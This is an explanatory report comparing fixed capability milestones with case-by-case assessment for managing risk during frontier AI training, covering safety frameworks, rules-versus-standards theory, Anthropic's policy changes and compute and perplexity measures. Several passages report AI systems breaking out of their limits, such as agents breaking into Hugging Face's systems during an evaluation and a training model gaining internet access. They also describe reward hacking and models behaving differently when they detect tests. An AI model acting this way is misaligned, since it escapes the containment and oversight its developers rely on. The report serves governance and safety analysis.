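# Fixed capability milestones or case-by-case assessment: managing risk while frontier AI models are trained

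## What training-stage risk rules are and what they can fix in advance

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Training-stage risk rules govern the training of such a model from start to finish, including the developer's tests of unfinished versions. Some of these rules are laws and others are published company policies. They also differ in how much they fix in advance. A rule may set a capability milestone, which is a level of ability at which stated duties begin. Company documents usually call this a "capability threshold". A rule may instead rely on flexible assessment, in which the developer judges each model's risk at the time, using evidence it selects.

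### How a frontier model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text and code through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that this simple objective yields surprisingly broad abilities, and warned that dangerous ones can arise unexpectedly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a very large predictor in a 2026 essay summarised in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Later techniques bring out what the predictor can do.

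Those later techniques make up post-training. The most important for risk is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve writing and running code, using tools, or working through a long series of steps, so the model acts on real computers at this stage. It does so inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything else. The model can also earn a high score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

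During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. Staff can test a checkpoint, use it for their own work or continue training from it. A test result describes only that checkpoint, and the next may be more capable. Developers can also use a strong model to test their safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommended using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the company's own sandboxes and find gaps, after a safety analysis of the exercise.

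Development does not always follow this sequence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve a model without a major new training run. A rule that imposed duties only at the start of large runs would not cover those improvements.

### Why risk arises before release

Theft is the most familiar route to harm. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the account checks and monitoring that surround a public product, and can train away its refusals. Anderljung and colleagues gave this kind of rapid spread, which lets users get around safeguards, as one reason to regulate frontier models. The weights become worth stealing once the model is capable, even if its developer never plans to release it.

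Using a model inside the company creates different risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees ran into failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. It then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it acts as its developer intends), added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Because the model went from use back to development, a rule that treats "training" and "use" as separate periods will be hard to apply to it.

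A model can also do damage while it is still in training or under test. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

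Safeguards during training differ from those for a released product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move forward. The model's alignment is least certain during research, so the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage, and it now holds that frontier training should have no live internet access. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which cover what it noticed and chose to publish and don't show how often similar events happen elsewhere.

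### History: where frontier safety frameworks came from

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such policy followed that September. OpenAI (2025) dates its own, the Preparedness Framework, to December 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

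### Trigger, evidence and response

A training-stage rule has three parts. The trigger creates a duty. The evidence requirement sets out what the developer must then show to start, continue or resume training. The response covers what happens if the developer cannot show it, and who decides. A drafter can fix any of these in advance and leave the others open, so choosing between fixed and flexible rules involves at least three decisions, each containing smaller ones.

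Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared used capability thresholds as triggers, but of very different kinds. xAI described quantitative thresholds and metrics. Microsoft chose qualitative ones, reasoning that they allow for differences between models and contexts while the understanding of risk assessment is still at an early stage. OpenAI's framework describes two levels in words. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. High requires safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. Critical also requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release.

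Even when a rule is written in advance, someone has to judge whether a model meets it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's description of Critical includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. No single test score can establish this, so a person has to decide whether a set of results fits the description, and how sure to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the duty to a model that "reaches" Critical. OpenAI acted on a weaker finding in August 2026, when preliminary test results for its upcoming model Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed development until the right safeguards were in place. The required degree of confidence is therefore a separate part of the trigger, and the developer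 decides it if the rule doesn't.

The evidence requirement is often the loosest part. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether they do, but the phrase sets no threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The proposal specifies what kind of document the developer would have to produce and much of what it would cover, but leaves how strong the argument must be to judgement.

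Pachocki's essay calls for a firmer rule, an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). His example is a successor to today's monitors of a model's written reasoning. Such a standard would fix both the trigger and the evidence requirement, although developers would still have to agree on what counts as a successor.

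Eight of METR's twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development. Meta's commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. Under Amazon's, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", which leaves the response almost entirely open. OpenAI's framework fixes the procedure but not the outcome. The advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

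Later OpenAI measures fix more of the response in advance. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that since August 2026, teams alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary have had 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. The time limit and the default are fixed, but people still judge whether the alarm is false. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) reports that under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The guidelines also require a colleague to write a dissent against each safety argument, and they give every senior reviewer a veto.

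The parts of a rule depend on one another. If the trigger is exact but the evidence requirement is vague, a developer knows when it must stop but has little idea what will let it resume. If the trigger is vague, even a strict automatic halt may never take effect, because the developer decides whether the condition has been met. A rule can also include exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 update allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms that circumstances have changed, announces the adjustment publicly and finds that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

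### One rule in three versions

Suppose that a developer runs a test of 100 cyberattack tasks on each checkpoint. The rule below is invented, as are all its numbers.

| | Fully fixed | Mixed | Fully flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A checkpoint solves 50 or more of the 100 tasks. | A checkpoint solves 50 or more of the 100 tasks. | The developer judges that a checkpoint poses a severe risk. |
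| Evidence requirement | An outside team fails to break out of the sandbox in ten days, and the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 planted violations. | The developer argues in writing, from evidence it selects, that containment and monitoring are adequate for this model. | The developer satisfies itself that its safeguards are adequate. |
| Response | Training stops within 24 hours and resumes only after both results. Nobody may grant an exception. | Training stops within 24 hours. The head of safety and the chief scientist must both agree before it resumes. | The developer takes the measures it considers proportionate. |

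If a checkpoint solves 48 tasks, the developer has no new duty under the fully fixed version and may keep training. It also knows exactly what it must do if a later checkpoint solves 50, so it can book the outside team and improve the monitor now. The weakness is that 48 and 50 are hardly different results. If the tasks were independent and the model's true success rate were exactly 50%, it would still score 48 or lower about 38% of the time. A poorly built sandbox also doesn't change the developer's duties until the score reaches 50.

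The mixed version stops training at the same point, since it has the same trigger. The developer can foresee the stop, but planning for it is harder because the developer has to guess what will persuade two particular people and may prepare the wrong evidence. But those two people can respond to something the drafters never thought of, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

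Under the fully flexible version, the number 48 has no special standing, and the developer has to weigh it with everything else it knows. A checkpoint at 48 that has twice probed the limits of its sandbox might justify a stop, while one at 60 in a tightly sealed environment might not. The developer gets no assurance that continuing training is acceptable, and an outsider could hardly show that the developer's decision was wrong.

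Another possible mixture keeps the threshold of 50 but also starts the duty when the developer cannot rule out that the model's true ability is at that level. The checkpoint at 48 would then almost certainly trigger the duty. This approach is close to how OpenAI handled Astra, and it causes some false alarms.

### Three standards of comparison

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a rule will require. It matters to the developer, which has to schedule engineers and computers, and to employees, rivals and regulators who want to know whether the developer kept its word. In the invented rule, predictability falls steadily from the left column to the right.

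A rule is relevant to a particular model if its duties match the risk the model poses, given its safeguards and setting. Microsoft's argument for qualitative thresholds rests on relevance. OpenAI's use of different safeguards at different stages has a similar basis, since the same model poses different risks in a sealed sandbox and on an employee's machine with internet access. A rule based on a fixed score can stop a harmless run or allow a dangerous one.

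A rule has validity over time if it still works as models and methods change. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear as OpenAI's models became better predictors. He expects more to appear soon, without knowing what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Any list of milestones written today has the same gap. Revision helps only so far. OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that sixteen months later the company said the document, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Case-by-case judgement can also go out of date. OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

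## Deciding how much to fix in advance

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. A *rule* is a requirement whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. A *standard* leaves someone to supply the content later, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. (The industry standards that technical bodies publish are different, and often consist of rules.) A capability milestone with a preset test and consequence is a rule, while flexible assessment is closer to a standard.

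### What each approach costs

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), compares how much work it takes to write and apply each. A rule takes more work to write, because its author must determine the right answer in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who wants to comply must work out what it requires, and so must whoever judges them. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule, since they can easily find out what it requires before they act.

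In a hypothetical example, writing a rule costs 100 units and each use costs 2, while writing a standard costs 10 and each use costs 12. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + 2n and the standard 10 + 12n, so they break even at nine uses and the rule is cheaper after that.

There are few frontier training runs, so a rule has few chances to save more than it cost to write. With five runs a year, a rule that has to be rewritten every year costs 110 in its first year, compared with 70 for the standard. At that pace, a rule has to last almost two years before it becomes cheaper than the standard.

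These figures leave out the cost of wrong decisions. Suppose each mistake costs 200, whether it lets a dangerous run continue or stops a harmless one. People applying the standard get one run in ten wrong, and the rule is wrong for one in fifty. Mistakes then add 100 a year to the cost of the standard and 20 to the cost of the rule, so the rule becomes cheaper, at 130 against 170. If the error rates are reversed, the standard is cheaper, at 90 against 210.

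With five runs a year, the rule is better if its greater accuracy saves more than 8 units per run. If a mistake costs 200 units, the rule must be right more than 4 percentage points more often. If a mistake costs 10,000 units, an advantage of just over 0.08 points is enough. So when the possible accident is very bad, drafting costs hardly matter, and the choice depends on which method makes fewer serious mistakes.

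A crude rule can lead to many mistakes, and adding detail is one way to reduce them without handing the decision to a judge. Kaplow (2012), in the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules*, separated the timing of a command from its level of detail. A milestone of 50 solved cyberattack tasks is simple. A milestone of 50 tasks in a sealed sandbox and 30 on a machine with internet access is more detailed but still fixed in advance. With the added detail, the rule stops fewer harmless runs and misses fewer dangerous ones, but only where its author foresaw the relevant differences.

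In law, courts and other adjudicators normally decide what a standard requires, but under flexible assessment the developer decides what the standard requires of its own conduct. Much of the disagreement about flexible rules for AI is therefore about who judges. Waiting for a court to rule would not help much, because a ruling cannot recover model weights that have already been stolen.

### Principles first, rules later

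In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) drew on this literature to advise governments on frontier AI. They use "principle" for what Kaplow calls a standard. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, and a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol is a rule. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum and expect the right point on it to differ between requirements.

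They advised beginning mostly with principles, but writing some requirements as rules from the start. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Over time, the approach should become more rule-based.

The advice rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if these don't hold. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty and have incentives that do not match the public interest.

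That assumption about incentives is in tension with the others because it implies that leaving decisions to developers is dangerous. The recommendation therefore requires close oversight. A voluntary company policy written in general principles follows only half of the advice, because nobody outside the company has the power to reject its interpretation of those principles.

### The case for fixing things in advance

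A developer that sets its stopping point early does so before it has paid for the training run and before customers are waiting for the model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first proposals for frontier safety frameworks and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, described the people who find this argument persuasive. They expect companies to do the wrong thing under pressure and want them to bind themselves as tightly as possible, because vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning.

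Karnofsky partly accepts this, but he replies that a pledge that no longer fits the situation will distort planning at a company that cares about risk, while a company that made the pledge to look good will drop it once keeping it hurts the company. This leaves out companies with mixed motives, where a pledge might tip a close decision, and his own account contains an example. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) on certain dangerous subjects better than they would have without its policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a published commitment secured that help.

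Another argument for fixed limits is that a limit binding every developer removes the advantage of one that refuses to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt to AI development but proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves. Equal treatment, though, may depend more on a common judge than on a fixed number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. The company concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A common judge would therefore need shared criteria, and criteria detailed enough to produce equal treatment would largely be rules.

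Schuett and colleagues write that rules are more predictable for developers and cost less to enforce. The best counterexample is Anthropic's experience with preset capability levels. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because it could see that models were approaching a threshold but couldn't tell whether they had passed it. The thresholds were ambiguous because they described abilities in words. A numerical score would have been clearer, but it might not have reflected how dangerous a model was.

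Another worry is that a developer will choose its criterion after seeing the result. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, raise a version of this worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They object that Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so is in effect "grading its own homework". Karnofsky answers that the older, stricter policy also put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. His account is a good reason to have the test results judged by someone who doesn't bear the consequences, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement to pause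 or slow down.

### The case for judgement

One argument for judgement, already reflected in the worked example, is that frontier models are few and differ from one another. But how often a rule is used depends on what it governs. If each of the five runs produces 20 checkpoints and the rule applies to every one, it is used 100 times a year. Even if it is rewritten every year, the rule then costs 300, compared with 1,210 for the standard. Checks that are much the same for every checkpoint, such as tests of the sandbox or deadlines for answering an alarm, are good candidates for fixing in advance. Overall decisions about whether a new kind of model is safe to train further come up far less often, and the cases are less alike.

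Unforeseen risks are a stronger argument against fixing tests in advance. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying they might miss emerging risks or prove too conservative. One of its own thresholds had proved too conservative. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously, but a year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need them.

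People assessing models case by case can also fail to foresee things, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. A rule can also set a minimum and leave the developer free to be stricter. Anthropic (2026) states in its record of policy changes that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it. This freedom lets a developer respond to models that turn out more dangerous than expected, but a rule also needs a procedure for revision in case a milestone turns out too strict.

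Karnofsky also worries, as do Schuett and colleagues, that people will work to satisfy the test and lose sight of its purpose. He calls this "goodharting" and gives an example from security. Anthropic put much effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that nobody could copy model weights quickly. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

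Testing schedules had a similar effect. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, and the company found that teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It once finished three days late and used the extra time to improve its elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. It then extended the interval to six months. A fixed target moves a company's resources whether or not the target is a good one, but important work may not happen at all unless something forces it, as with the jailbreak defences. Even there, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

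The argument from knowledge is that developers understand their models better than any rule-maker does. Schuett and colleagues rely on it when they assume that regulators lack expertise and access to information. But a developer can also exploit its knowledge by exaggerating how burdensome a safeguard would be or playing down a worrying result, and an outsider may be unable to check. A fixed rule prevents some of that bargaining, but it imposes the same safeguard on a developer for whom the burden really is high. Better information for the regulator would help under either approach, so this argument is less decisive than it first looks.

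### Anthropic's pledge and what replaced it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy is the most direct test in the record of the value of committing in advance. It tied capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", each a set of required safeguards. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

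Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace from the 2023 text. That text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also urge the US government to act. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

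The policy became more flexible in stages, as its change log shows. The safety margin in the first column is the gap between the level that sets off an alarm and the level considered dangerous.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests specified in advance, with a sixfold safety margin | Anthropic must make a case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Thresholds described in words, with Anthropic deciding whether a model has crossed them |
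| Evidence requirement | Specific safeguards for each level | Outcomes that the safeguards must achieve, with fewer prescribed details | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
| Response | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | The same, with a wider exception for competitors' conduct | A commitment to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

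This is the opposite direction from the one Schuett and colleagues recommended, although Anthropic hopes its recommendations will become "increasingly specific over time".

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help expert teams create new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, a level Anthropic does not promise to reach by itself.

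The commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Commercial pressure would be greatest in that situation, and the policy leaves Anthropic to judge whether to delay.

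Several duties remain fixed. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that gives its reasons for continuing. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. Under version 3.0, these reports must cover public models and any model in internal use that Anthropic judges to pose significant additional risk. They don't have to cover a model that is still in training and not yet in use, although the old pledge covered training.

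#### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

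In the announcement, Anthropic also says that evidence about risk can be inconclusive, and gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. A company that paused on evidence like this would have a weak case for persuading others to pause too.

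Anthropic also cited slow government action and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as the highest of the research organisation RAND's security levels for model weights, which RAND considers "currently not possible". Karnofsky sees the change mainly as correcting design flaws, and says the poor prospects for regulation were not new. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the expected protections in that time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or something with a similar effect.

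#### What the critics answered

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change and became more favourable, but they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, an actual pause would have signalled that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. They doubt that a report admitting high risk would do the same. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks that while the evidence is ambiguous, the world would treat a lone pause as a false alarm.

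Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that copying Anthropic would be enough, since he considers even its standard "woefully inadequate". But Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic state its limits honestly than make a promise it would not have kept, and they had always thought a pause unlikely.

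Their strongest objection is that Anthropic could have bound itself to measures that would barely weaken its competitive position. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying any model above a set capability. The collective-action problem explains why a company might refuse to stop for years while its rivals carry on, but not why it could not make these smaller commitments.

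The episode is an incomplete test of commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards in place because it could no longer show that the risk was low. The commitment worked in that case, at what the company calls reasonable cost. Anthropic then removed the pledge before reaching a level at which keeping it would have been very expensive. A promise that a company can rewrite was never likely to survive that point, and this weakness is at least as strong an argument for outside enforcement as for case-by-case judgement.

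#### What happened under the new policy

The remaining thresholds have also changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automation. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Its reason was that such progress need not accelerate further, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same threshold defines "highly capable", so changing it also changes when the commitments to delay apply.

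Public goals have had some success even without a threat to stop training if they are missed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had until January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, after comparing the method with bounties run between April and September. This modestly supports Karnofsky's view that a public, achievable target can drive work. However, Anthropic chose the goal partly because it looked achievable, and it judged the result itself.

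In November 2026 the company also slowed down without a pledge that required it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. Amodei called this a proactive step that no safety problem had prompted, and spoke of "costly delays". Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

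The six-week delay is far shorter than the pause, potentially lasting years, that Karnofsky feared under the old policy, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if faced with a pause that long. The delay is also hard for outsiders to plan around. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported that the company will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

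## Choosing the measure that defines a milestone

Anthropic found that thresholds described in words can be ambiguous. A drafter can instead define a milestone by the computing power used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, its score on a set of tasks, or an estimate of the harm it might cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found a trade-off among such measures. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. The rule is meant to limit risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

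A milestone can stop a training run only if someone can read its measure before the run ends. Developers normally want their models to score well on tests, but a milestone that triggers a burdensome duty gives developers who hope to avoid that duty a reason to want a poor score.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for pretraining is:

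training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just above the level at which the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

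The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data, so it knows the total compute before training starts. None of the other measures gives as firm a figure that early.

But the total is a poor measure of what the operations achieve. If a better algorithm gets the same result from a third of the compute, a model trained with 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP will match the one above while staying well under the threshold. Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. Suppose the model writes one trillion tokens while attempting tasks and then learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes six, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 8% of the pretraining total. The gain in ability could be far out of proportion to the added compute. Letting the finished model reason for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 may also greatly improve its answers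 without adding to training compute.

A developer can also avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one and counting only the small model's compute. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer scrutiny and some precautionary security, and not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

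### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Take a test text of N tokens that the model did not see in training. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Pretraining reduces log-perplexity on the training data, so a developer can track it throughout the run with little extra computation.

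#### Pachocki's proposal

In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki calls for an industry limit on development and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. He chose perplexity because he sees pretraining as the main source of new abilities. He calls the pretrained model a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Benchmarks keep going out of date (running GPT-2 on most modern ones would make little sense), but he expects progress in pretraining to remain informative.

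He also published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times reported that the company keeps this code out of training. The middle column of the table below converts each figure into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
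|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | A forecast: further transformative abilities of an unknown kind |

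Much of Pachocki's urgency comes from the mathematics result. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model at about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining, where people have missed simple ideas for years, and that it could conceivably begin in 2027. AI would then be improving the process that gives models new abilities. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe.

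OpenAI's figures improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

The industry limit he wants would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". He also wants developers to have shared norms by the time anyone first uses a model in the range of 0.68 to 0.70. These norms would cover how to evaluate such models, how to attack the safety cases made for them, and what to disclose. The range is his forecast of where new abilities will appear, not a proposed limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

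Pachocki also expects models in that range to be more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained, and expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, but would find it much harder to influence its own perplexity during pretraining. The essay doesn't state this advantage of perplexity explicitly.

#### Comparing developers

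Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, the first of which is that developers use different training data and test texts. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, add a further difficulty. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well. Each has a total log loss of 500 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the sum of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model's loss is 2 nats per token and the second's is 2.5.

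| | 250 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 500 / 250 = 2.0 | 500 / 200 = 2.5 |
| Perplexity | e^2.0 ≈ 7.4 | e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 |
| Bits per character | 500 / (0.693 × 1,000) ≈ 0.72 | 0.72 |

The model that splits the text into fewer tokens has a much worse perplexity, although the two models are equally good. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference, because both models are scored on the same 1,000 characters. (The 0.693 is ln 2, which converts nats into bits.) But scores on different texts still cannot be compared, because a model usually needs fewer bits per character for repetitive computer code than for a novel.

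Microsoft showed that a direct comparison between companies' models is possible. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Microsoft used the same tokenizer as OpenAI and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test set. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested using bits per byte, which works like bits per character, to compare other companies' models.

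A wider scheme would need a test text that no developer had trained on. Published text may already be in the training data, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to every rival. An outside body could keep a confidential collection and run the test itself, but developers would have to give it access to their unreleased base models. Mowshowitz considers comparison between companies less urgent. He argues that changes in the number within one company's series of models matter most at first.

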